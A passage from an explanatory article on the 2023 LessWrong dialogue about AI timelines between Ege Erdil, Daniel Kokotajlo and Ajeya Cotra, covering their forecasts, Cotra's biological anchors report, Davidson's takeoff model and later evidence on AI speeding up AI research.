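# The 2023 LessWrong dialogue on AI timelines between Ege Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra

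## Who took part, what they were asked and what they predicted

*AI Timelines* is a written conversation between three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, about how soon AI will transform the world. People in the field call such forecasts "timelines". The conversation appeared on 10 November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, moderated. He writes in the introduction that each of the three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question and that they still disagreed substantially. They typed to one another for three hours. Kokotajlo and Cotra argued first, then both argued with Erdil, whose timeline was by far the longest.

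Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, worked at OpenAI on a team that makes models more capable. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and had written the forecasting report that started much of the later debate. Erdil worked at Epoch, a research group that collects data on trends in AI, and was building his own versions of a newer model derived from the one in Cotra's report.

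### The two questions

Habryka wanted something more definite than "how soon is AI going to be a really big deal?", so he set two questions. In the first, the remote-work question, he asked in what year AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". He took the wording from one of Cotra's slide decks. "Current" means the jobs of 2023, so new kinds of work invented later don't count. Limiting the question to remote jobs excludes robotics, since remote workers do everything through a computer.

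The question resolves once AI systems capable of doing the jobs exist, even if no employer has bought one. Actual replacement takes longer, because firms have to learn to trust the systems and reorganise around them. Cotra asked Erdil whether perfect digital copies of a productive human would transform the economy. He said they eventually would, but expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as much as a decade, because people would not start using them at once. Kokotajlo made the same distinction between capability and replacement when a reader asked about his dates. He thought AI would become able to do the remote jobs and nearly all other jobs within about a year of each other, with the replacement itself coming later, so unemployment figures for 2027 would not test his forecast.

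The second question asks when "the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants" will be 1,000 times greater than in 2023. It is a proxy for a physical transformation of the world well beyond what software alone would bring about. Habryka called both questions very far from perfect as measures of AI risk, and guessed that both events would come later than what most people have in mind when they give their timelines.

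### The medians

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The three gave these:

| Forecaster | Remote-work question | Energy question |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2031 |
| Cotra | 13 years | on the graph only |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2177 |

In the conversation, the median dates given for the remote-work question were 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2037 for Cotra and around 2065 for Erdil, each with a wide spread. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would be longer than 175. Cotra gave about 25% to a world at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median and about 15% to one at least as slow as Erdil's. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduced the three curves and observed that they overlap a good deal and have the same shape, stretched by different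 amounts. He thought simply mixing them would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo's curve has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Habryka warned that the graphs were rough, especially at the two ends, so the overlap is more trustworthy than any exact figure in the tails.

The energy medians are much further apart. A reader took Kokotajlo's median of 2031 from the graph. Erdil's, 2177, comes from a caption because it lies beyond the graph's right-hand edge, and Cotra's appears only as a dotted line. Kokotajlo's median implies a thousandfold increase in eight years, so energy use would multiply by about 2.4 every year. Erdil's spreads the same increase over 154 years, which requires growth of about 4.6% a year, or a doubling roughly every fifteen years. Erdil was the most cautious of the three, but even his median implies faster sustained growth than industrial society has managed so far,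 since another reader worked out from historical figures that world energy use had never doubled in much less than twenty years.

Erdil said his general distrust of arguments with wild conclusions weighed most heavily on this question. The group agreed to leave the question and talk about remote work.

### Cotra's biological anchors report

All three compared their views with the same family of compute-based forecasts. These forecasts estimate how much training compute a very capable AI would need and when somebody will have that much. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI. In these forecasts, better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

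Cotra built the best-known model of this type between 2019 and 2020 and released it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described this more concretely as economic growth about ten times faster than before.

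The model has four inputs, and the hardest to estimate is the training compute that transformative AI would have required with the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how much more was necessary, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, the "anchors" of the title. The central ones start from the human brain. Kokotajlo recalled their structure in the dialogue, and it comes to a product of three numbers:

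training compute = (operations per second of a model on the scale of the brain) × (number of training examples) × (seconds of experience per example)

The last factor adds nothing to the training compute needed if an AI can learn from examples that last about a second. In the middle version of the anchor, an example lasts between 10^4 and 10^6 seconds (roughly three hours to twelve days), which raises the compute needed by four to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This factor is based on the idea that skills with slow feedback, such as running a company, need far more training compute than skills with fast feedback, such as balancing a broom. The dialogue calls this the horizon length hypothesis, and this report calls it the task-length hypothesis. Kokotajlo believed in it much less than Cotra originally had.

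Another anchor adds up all the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, and serves as a very generous upper guess. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This gave her a probability distribution over the compute required.

The remaining inputs account for changes over time. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, cheaper chips let a dollar buy more operations, and companies become willing to spend more on a single training run. For each year, the model multiplies spending by operations per dollar to find the largest affordable run. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by then is the share of the distribution of requirements that lies below that figure.

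With Cotra's best guesses, this gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says these figures were close to her overall view at the time. The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the report's own alternative medians of 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. Cotra had warned on release that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent her employer's view.

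One reviewer of the *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework assumes less than its critics think. Someone who believes that data is the real bottleneck can still use it by setting the requirement much higher and letting it fall at whatever rate data collection improves. That is a fair defence of the structure, but it also means that the structure alone rules out very little and the results depend mostly on the inputs.

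### The 2022 revision and the input that was wrong

By August 2022 Cotra had brought her median forward by ten years, to about 2040. She gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A reader noticed that these figures imply a surprisingly steep drop in probability, from 3.75 percentage points per year between 2036 and 2040 to one point per year in the 2040s.

Cotra told Kokotajlo in the dialogue that two of her reasons were connected. She had come to think that the event to forecast was an AI that could speed up AI research, because progress after that point would be very fast. Such an AI would need less of the human ability to pick up very unfamiliar things. That ability had been her main reason for expecting long, compute-intensive training tasks, so she now expected training to require less compute.

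Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces the largest error in Cotra's report to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the rate to around 30% because she expected researchers to make slower progress on transformative AI than on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later data from Epoch put the figure for frontier models near 200%. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

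Differences in growth rate that look small have a large effect here because they compound. Alexander says effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but actually grew 10.7-fold. He puts the total growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold.

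The participants had corrected part of this by the time of the dialogue. Erdil estimated that better algorithms were doubling effective compute every year, and Kokotajlo and Cotra both agreed.

### Davidson's addition

Cotra's model assumes that human researchers improve algorithms at a steady pace. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, partly capable AI systems take over some of the work of improving algorithms and chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute required and better chips increase the supply, so more capable systems arrive sooner and take over more of the work.

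Davidson was mainly interested in how long this process would take, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AGI (artificial general intelligence). His report for Open Philanthropy defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. According to Alexander, the loop also moved the model's median arrival date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the result was 2030.

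Kokotajlo told Habryka how he thought the curve would look from inside an AI company. At the start, where he placed 2023, coding assistants and chatbots help engineers work slightly faster. Later, every researcher has a team of virtual engineers who work at ten times human speed but sometimes make dumb mistakes. On the last and steepest stretch, a million AI agents do the research in parallel while humans watch the metrics improve.

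### What each of them made of the model

All three had ties to this work but trusted it to different degrees. Cotra had supplied its foundation, Kokotajlo had written most of the section of Davidson's post that sets out the framework, and Epoch, where Erdil worked, had built the interactive version.

Kokotajlo called Cotra's model, with the extensions by Davidson and Epoch, the best available, and used it as his starting point, though he objected to many of its details. In 2020 he had compared it with about half a dozen alternatives, including surveys of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic growth, and inference from stock prices. The alternatives seemed worse the longer he looked at them, and he gave them only a little weight. His distribution for the compute requirement was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's, and much of the first half of the dialogue is about why.

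Cotra still reasoned in terms of compute but had moved away from the brain as the unit of measurement. She now thought it was better to ask how many more steps were needed, each the size of the gap between a GPT model and its half-generation successor. She regarded language models trained on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, as the default route, whereas in 2020 she had seen this as one possibility among several.

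Erdil accepted the logic of Davidson's model but doubted that it was complete. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and judge that something like it had captured all or most of what mattered, which he considered high confidence for so uncertain a subject. He said that if he were sure of the model, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote work. If it was missing something important, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

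By rough arithmetic, Erdil's doubt about the compute-based model could account for nearly all of the gap between Cotra's median of 13 years and his of 40. Suppose he uses Cotra's numbers in the half of his probability where the model holds. She gave about 15% to worlds as slow as his median world or slower, so about 85% to faster ones, and half of 85% is 42.5%. To reach 50% by his median date, in the mid-2060s, he needs only 7.5 points from the other half, which implies about a 15% chance in that half of AI that can do the remote jobs by then.

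## Why Kokotajlo said four years and Cotra thirteen

Kokotajlo and Cotra both pictured an agent built from a large language model, a system that does a remote worker's job by reading, writing and running programs on a computer. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo said he felt they agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right. Their medians differ by nine years because they disagree about how much more training and engineering such an agent needs and how soon AI will speed up AI research.

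### Training on long tasks

In her 2020 report, Cotra relied on the task-length hypothesis and put most of her probability on versions of the brain anchor in which training examples are typically long. Kokotajlo expected nearly all of the training to consist of short predictions, such as guessing what comes next in a text, with practice on long tasks as a "cherry on top". He claimed that an AI trained on 100 trillion one-second predictions would probably need no more than 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) each, and perhaps fewer.

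| Part of the training | Examples | Seconds per example | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short predictions | 10^14 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Kokotajlo's long tasks | 10^8 | 10^6 | 10^14 |
| For comparison: every example long | 10^14 | 10^4 to 10^6 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

About one example in a million is a long task, but the long tasks together take as many seconds as all the short predictions, so adding them doubles the compute needed. If every example were long, training would need an extra four to six orders of magnitude of compute. That would take seven to eleven years at the growth in effective compute that Cotra's report assumed, or four to six years at the actual rate that Alexander later gave.

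The example shows that training on long tasks is feasible if 100 million of them are enough, but it gives no reason to believe they are. Kokotajlo also allowed for a few years of tinkering before the method worked. By November 2023 Cotra had come to agree with him about task length, so the task-length hypothesis explains much of the gap between his forecast and her 2020 forecast, but little of the gap that remained in the dialogue. She still expected it to take larger models and more tinkering than he did, and gave two weaknesses of language models as reasons.

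### In-context learning and robustness

In-context learning means learning from a model's input, without retraining. Cotra thought language models were bad at it and weren't improving much. People had praised GPT-3 for this skill, but she had found that one of the weakest claims about the model. A user would show GPT-3 a few English sentences with their French translations, and it would translate the next one. GPT-3 had already learned both languages in training, so the examples only indicated that the task was translation.

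GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in 2023, could learn the rules of a new game from a description and play it, though Cotra acknowledged it might have seen the game in training. She still found its in-context learning "quite subhuman" compared with its coding. She suspected this was why AI agents failed when testers gave them tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

Cotra thought the weakness could be overcome. A language model has already learned a lot about human professions, so it has less to learn on the job. Engineers can also make an agent write down what it learns and look it up later. She expected these remedies to require extra scale or work.

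Kokotajlo replied that GPT-4 was far better at this than GPT-3, and that the abstract argument seemed weaker when he thought concretely about AI research. GPT-4 could already code well, and he didn't think ten years and four orders of magnitude of training compute separated it from an automated OpenAI engineer that thinks at ten times human speed. Cotra thought a gap of that size was about right, and pointed out that four orders of magnitude is less than two full GPT generations.

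Cotra's other worry was robustness, the ability to keep behaving sensibly when an input is very odd or designed to cause trouble. She compared language models with the vision systems in self-driving cars, which five to ten years earlier had seemed good enough except in rare or hostile situations. Fixing those exceptions took bigger models and a lot more work on the cars. Kokotajlo thought agents could make errors as long as they noticed them and recovered well enough for a large group of agents to make progress together. Cotra agreed, and said the question was whether even that would take four years or longer.

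Cotra also argued that when the choice is between "within four years" and "later", doubt about any single obstacle mostly favours "later". One of the others asked why the same wouldn't hold for twenty years. She said it wasn't insane to think so, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes across a society in twenty years than in four. Her argument works well against someone who is confident of success within four years, but less well against Kokotajlo, whose median already left half of his probability for later dates.

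Steve Newman made a more specific objection in the comments on LessWrong. He reasoned that a system that could fill 99% of remote jobs would at least have to complete a software project that takes a reasonably skilled person a week. He argued that such a project requires long-term memory and a process of exploring, backtracking and revising, and that language models lacked both. He expected workarounds such as an external store of notes or chained prompts to be too rigid for messy real work.

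Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would require progress on both. He saw significant progress already and expected more within one to three years, and he thought that what Newman called workarounds might be enough after some years of experimentation. He said that if no such progress came in four years, he would admit he had been totally wrong about something.

### Schlep

Kokotajlo and Cotra had both underestimated "schlep", the participants' word for the tedious engineering that turns a capable model into a useful system. Cotra said that the products of 2023 were about as good as those she had imagined for 2021. Kokotajlo had assumed that at least one company would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", and he now blamed that assumption on the planning fallacy and too much faith in efficient markets. He had come to think that schlep and the companies' lack of conviction, more than a lack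 of compute, might hold AI back over the next five years. He found that "a bit of a scary conclusion", presumably because companies can fix both problems faster than they can build chip factories.

Cotra and Kokotajlo drew different lessons from the same disappointment. Cotra concluded that impressive lab results turn into economic value slowly, and she expected the same delay when companies tried to use AI for their own research. Kokotajlo concluded that the models were capable enough, but that products needed time to work properly and find customers. An AI company can skip much of that when it uses a system internally, so he expected AI companies to have automated engineers well before the wider economy did. By then, he thought, AI could also do much of the tedious work.

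To support this, he bet that if AI progress stopped in 2023, the economic value of AI would still grow by orders of magnitude by 2030 as people built on the existing models. Another participant doubted that it would grow by as much as two orders of magnitude, and added that growing from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is easier than growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Doubling the speed of AI research, this participant said, looked more like the harder of the two. Kokotajlo conceded that two orders of magnitude was probably the upper limit, but he disputed the comparison. He said doubling the speed of AI progress was easy because so many easy improvements were still available.

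Revenue has grown quickly since. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Revenue therefore grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025. The models also improved greatly over the same period, so the figures can't settle a bet about what people would build if the models stopped improving.

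### Would automated engineers make research ten times faster?

Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with automated engineers, and that the same was probably true of most research there. Habryka wondered how, since most recent progress seemed to him to have come from running existing designs on more chips, and faster engineers don't increase the supply of chips.

Kokotajlo explained that the tenfold figure applied only to algorithms. He thought many easy algorithmic improvements remained, followed by harder ones that would take human scientists decades. He also guessed that algorithms had supplied about half of past progress. On that split, if algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute kept growing at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Erdil thought algorithms had contributed considerably less than compute, which would make the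 overall speedup smaller.

Kokotajlo said he would have answered differently in the past, when he took the brain comparison more seriously. If AGI needed a network with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), automated engineers would use up the easy improvements and then wait for bigger computers.

Cotra agreed that algorithms could still improve a lot. She suspected that each half-generation of GPT had required hard work on many unglamorous problems, such as handling long inputs efficiently and spreading a model over many chips without leaving them idle. But she thought "10x is a lot", and that a system that looked like an OpenAI engineer wouldn't deliver it at once. She expected 10x, and later 100x, to come after a period in which companies rearranged their work around the first such systems.

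METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published much better evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks with internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

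The estimate is imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) gives METR's interval as 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the figure drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Even so, a doubling is more than some close observers had predicted. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

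A doubling of overall progress sounds far short of Kokotajlo's tenfold, but the two numbers measure different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the doubling implies for the researchers themselves. She had by then joined METR, though she took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

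1. Progress comes from training compute and from algorithms. If training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. With algorithms supplying half of earlier progress the factor is 3, and with two thirds it is 2.5. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from the computing power for their experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
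3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, keeping up the doubled pace takes a labour speed-up of perhaps 10.

Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Those researchers would be close to the engineer Kokotajlo imagined in 2023. Under her square-root rule, though, ten times the labour with fixed computing power for experiments improves algorithms only about three times as fast. Kokotajlo's tenfold speedup would take a hundred times the labour. Her caution in the dialogue about the size of the effect looks right.

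Estimates differ on how large a labour speed-up is needed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, about Anthropic's Mythos model, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and rejects Anthropic's own view, which implied around fortyfold. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a labour speed-up of about twelvefold, close to her figure of ten. That agreement deserves little weight. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

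Kokotajlo also claimed that research would accelerate even if the supply of chips did not, and Anthropic's experience is a poor test of this. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers suddenly get more done, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause, and counting it brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

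Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress if experimental compute stays fixed, and ten times the progress if compute also grows tenfold. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Still, automated engineers and chips seem to work best together, so a tenfold speed-up from engineers alone seems less likely.

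Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

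A company's model grading its own contribution is weak evidence for the exact percentage, though the direction is hard to doubt. The figure also measures how much of the work the model does, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, no more than a tenth of the original working time can remain at human speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Cotra had expected companies to need time to rearrange their work for this kind of reason.

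### The compute overhang

In 2023, AI companies could still scale up training quickly by spending more on chips already for sale. The participants called this room for growth the compute overhang. Cotra said the companies had until recently trained their models on "chump change". She expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, further growth would require new data centres and chip factories, and the machines to equip them, so progress would slow.

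Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before the cheap growth ran out. Kokotajlo, whose median was four years, gave about 50%. Habryka pointed out that the overhang exaggerates disagreements of this kind. Someone who thinks the remaining cheap growth is enough will have a very early median, while someone who thinks it falls slightly short will have a much later one, because they expect to wait through the slow period that follows.

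Cotra found it hard to argue about the difference between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50%, which she called "literally one bit of evidence". In odds, these are 1:3 and 1:1, so to move from her estimate to his, she would need evidence that is three times as likely if AI succeeds within four years as if it doesn't. That is about 1.6 bits, which is still very little. Two heads in a row are stronger evidence that a coin has heads on both sides, since they are four times as likely with such a coin as with a fair one.

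Yet that much evidence would move Cotra's median from thirteen years to four. She put 25% on the first four years, about six percentage points a year, and another 25% on the next nine, under three points a year. When probability is spread that thinly, a small change in belief can move the median by many years. The gap between 4 and 13 therefore overstates their disagreement, and neither forecaster could have pointed to a decisive fact that the other had overlooked.

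### Hofstadter's law

Cotra's broader complaint was that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil said the same difference separated him from Cotra. Kokotajlo suspected that the other two wanted to multiply the expected wait, while he thought adding about three years was enough. One of them confirmed this, saying that multiplying was the right way to lengthen any forecast and that adding a fixed amount needed a strong reason specific to the subject.

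There is a good case for multiplying the forecast rather than adding a fixed delay, because a forecaster who underestimates difficulty will usually do so at every step, and a longer project has more steps. A fixed delay makes sense only if a single obstacle causes it, and none of the obstacles discussed in the dialogue was that self-contained.

Kokotajlo answered that the law describes the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not forecasts that extend a trend. Nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halves the slope to allow for delays. His own early scenarios did consist of imagined steps, so he had stretched them. He could easily picture success in 2025, and doubled the wait to reach 2027. The later scenarios rested more on trends, so he left them alone. He was willing to add a few more years, but thought adding fifteen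 was very implausible. He also assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI down by more than a year, though he hoped they would.

Adding three years and doubling the wait give similar results for his own forecast, since two years becomes five or four. The results differ much more for long forecasts, where thirteen years becomes sixteen or twenty-six.

His point about trends is sound, and Cotra's 2020 underestimate of algorithmic progress supports it. But a trend in compute only shows when a training run of a certain size will become affordable. It doesn't show whether a run of that size is enough, or how much engineering must follow before the result can do somebody's job. Cotra expected delays on both counts, and she cited self-driving cars as a warning against thinking that something is only a few years away because one can see how to build it.

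## Why Erdil said forty years, and the replies

Erdil thought even Cotra allowed too little for Hofstadter's law, but his forecast was longer mainly because he gave the compute-based model only a 50% chance of being right. If the model was wrong, he assumed a long wait, as is appropriate for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan to build.

### Doubting the model

Erdil couldn't say what the model was missing, and he thought any one candidate was unlikely. His own record made him cautious. He recalled that he had once taken Cotra's evolution anchor as a solid upper limit on the compute required, and only later noticed that the estimate left out a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, so one success is weak evidence about how much computation evolution usually needs. He found that correcting for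 this made no real difference, but he had missed something that could have mattered.

Cotra thought the model deserved more trust because it covers so many possibilities, including the agents built from language models that she and Kokotajlo expected, a simulation of evolution, and messier methods in between. She also said that people who forecast AI from computing power had done better than anyone else, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec was looking "super good". Erdil, who hadn't read Moravec's book, understood that in 1988 Moravec had predicted machines comparable to the human brain by about 2010. If they arrived in 2037, Cotra's median, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22.

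Cotra also argued that anyone who had started at 50% should have moved well above it after seeing what larger models could do. Erdil replied that he expected more compute to make AI more interesting even in worlds where scaling never reached AGI, so the progress so far didn't distinguish those worlds from ones where it would. His reply is only partly convincing, because scaling could have stalled at any size, and each tenfold increase without a stall rules out some of the worlds he had in mind.

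Erdil's distrust of wild conclusions also affected his answer on remote work, though less than his answer on energy. One of the others called wildness a poor guide to truth compared with building models and arguing about them. Erdil defended his distrust with the Kelly criterion, which tells gamblers what share of their money to stake, given their own estimate of the odds. Cautious gamblers stake less than this in case their estimate is wrong, which in effect moves them part of the way towards the market's odds. The rule is hard to apply to AI, since Erdil himself thought it difficult to tell what market prices would look like if investors expected AGI soon.

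Rough arithmetic reproduces his median of 40 years, using an 85% chance by then if the model holds and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The same arithmetic can be extended to his longer waits. Only the last column below comes from Erdil. The second is an assumption, and the third is chosen to give the right total.

| Years after 2023 | Chance by then if the model holds | Chance by then if it doesn't | Erdil's overall chance |
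|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 75 | 95% | 38% | 67% |
| 175 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

On these figures, the median wait if the model doesn't work is about 130 years. Most of Erdil's scenarios fall well before or long after 40 years, so a small change in his probabilities can move his median a lot. If he had given the model a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, his median would have been about 30 years.

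Kokotajlo asked Erdil, "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil said his median rested on intuition and expressed the odds he would accept in a bet. He did argue against 300, saying he doubted that AI was too hard to achieve with three centuries of better hardware and software. To argue against 3, he described what he expected AI to be like in the 2030s.

### Erdil's median world

In that description, companies keep scaling until a single training run uses 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, perhaps five to ten years after 2023. Then they run into limits on chip supply, and progress in hardware and software slows. After ten years a leading AI company might earn about $30 billion a year, which would make AI "valuable but not economically transformative". Within five years an AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for secondary-school students.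 AI could pass for human in casual conversation and still be unable to do an ordinary job.

Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if OpenAI used such a system as an engineer. Erdil thought it might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to fix slow and complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. He didn't think anything notable would happen even if a reckless company secretly put its AI in charge in 2030, because the AI wouldn't be able to run the company. Kokotajlo agreed that the systems of 2023 had all these faults, but expected them to diminish quickly. He also thought that AI with poor research judgment could still speed up research by doing the engineering.

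Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the dialogue in January 2025 and thought it held up well, since most of the disagreements were still unresolved. His view had moved towards Kokotajlo's, and his own forecast was roughly the geometric mean of Kokotajlo's and Cotra's original forecasts, or about seven years. He judged that AI was progressing substantially faster than in Erdil's median world. OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, and if revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue instead of ten. Greenblatt also expected an Olympiad gold medal that year.

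He was right about the medal. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue, and AI has since gone far beyond that in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. Revenue has also exceeded Erdil's forecast. At the growth rates Todd found for the leading companies, a firm starting from OpenAI's $4 billion would have passed $30 billion in 2026. The forecast about training runs isn't due until 2028.

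Erdil accepted the two misses and cut his median for remote work to 30 years. He did not cut it further because he thought coherence and agency had improved only about as fast as he had expected. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch, discussed his reasons. AI companies' revenue had changed Erdil's view more than AI's progress in mathematics had. He had expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but it had barely slowed. Automating mathematics would add little to the economy by itself, since few people are paid to do it and science has many other bottlenecks.

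Erdil also argued that agency should come late. People differ enormously at chess. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of progress in hardware and software to go from club level to world champion level. Such a wide spread suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Almost everyone, though, can carry out a simple plan and adjust it when something changes. Erdil took this narrow spread as a sign that evolution had heavily optimised people for the skill, and that machines would need longer to match it. His example was Anthropic's Claude playing Pokémon. Claude had seen many walkthroughs in training and still took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave.

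That example is out of date, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. But models still have a weakness in long games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes tests by Lowe and Keemink on the card game Slay the Spire, in which frontier models matched the average human player but fell behind experts as runs got longer. Erdil's expectation about coherence has held up better than his others, though models now lose coherence much later than they did in 2023.

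### From the savannah to the boardroom

Erdil expected coherence and similar problems to persist partly because he doubted that AI would soon be good at transfer, which means using what it has learned in one domain to become competent quickly in a very different one. Cotra's example was humans, who evolved to hunt antelope but use the same brains to build rockets and run companies. She said language models already generalised further than sceptics had predicted in 2020, but could do nothing like that.

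Without this ability, Erdil thought, AI would be very good at some things and have "bizarre failure modes" in others. He had heard that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, although a full solution to the game was probably in its training data. Readers who tested this found that GPT-4 could follow the rules but often missed winning moves.

Cotra also leaned slightly towards thinking that human-like transfer was unlikely within a decade, which surprised one of the others. But she thought AI could transform research without it, because companies would train their systems on the work they wanted done. She said an AI engineer would have instincts for code, much as a grizzly bear has an inherited instinct for catching salmon. Given a body, the AI engineer would not quickly learn to hunt, whereas a Stone Age baby brought to the present could learn to program. Cotra admitted that such systems might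 leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", and said this was why she found Erdil's world plausible.

Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI ends up doing nearly all the research at the company developing it, and Erdil said that at that point he would be 95% confident of AGI by 2027. This surprised Cotra, who thought an AI might do research on its own and still be unable to do everything else. Erdil explained that he had taken the scenario to mean that AI could run the whole company. If it could automate only the research, he might hardly change his forecast. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast therefore supports Cotra's claim about specialised systems, but it would not have changed Erdil's forecast much.

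By the time Erdil described his median world, another participant had proposed a test that could change his forecast. A company would train an AI to pick up new video games, using platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then give it its first first-person shooter. The AI would pass if it was decent at the game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025 he would "update substantially towards agreeing with you". According to Habryka's summary, Erdil's forecast would then look more like Cotra's, and if skills transferred extremely well between tasks, Cotra's would move close to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo didn't think his forecast depended on such transfer.

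### Agents in unfamiliar games

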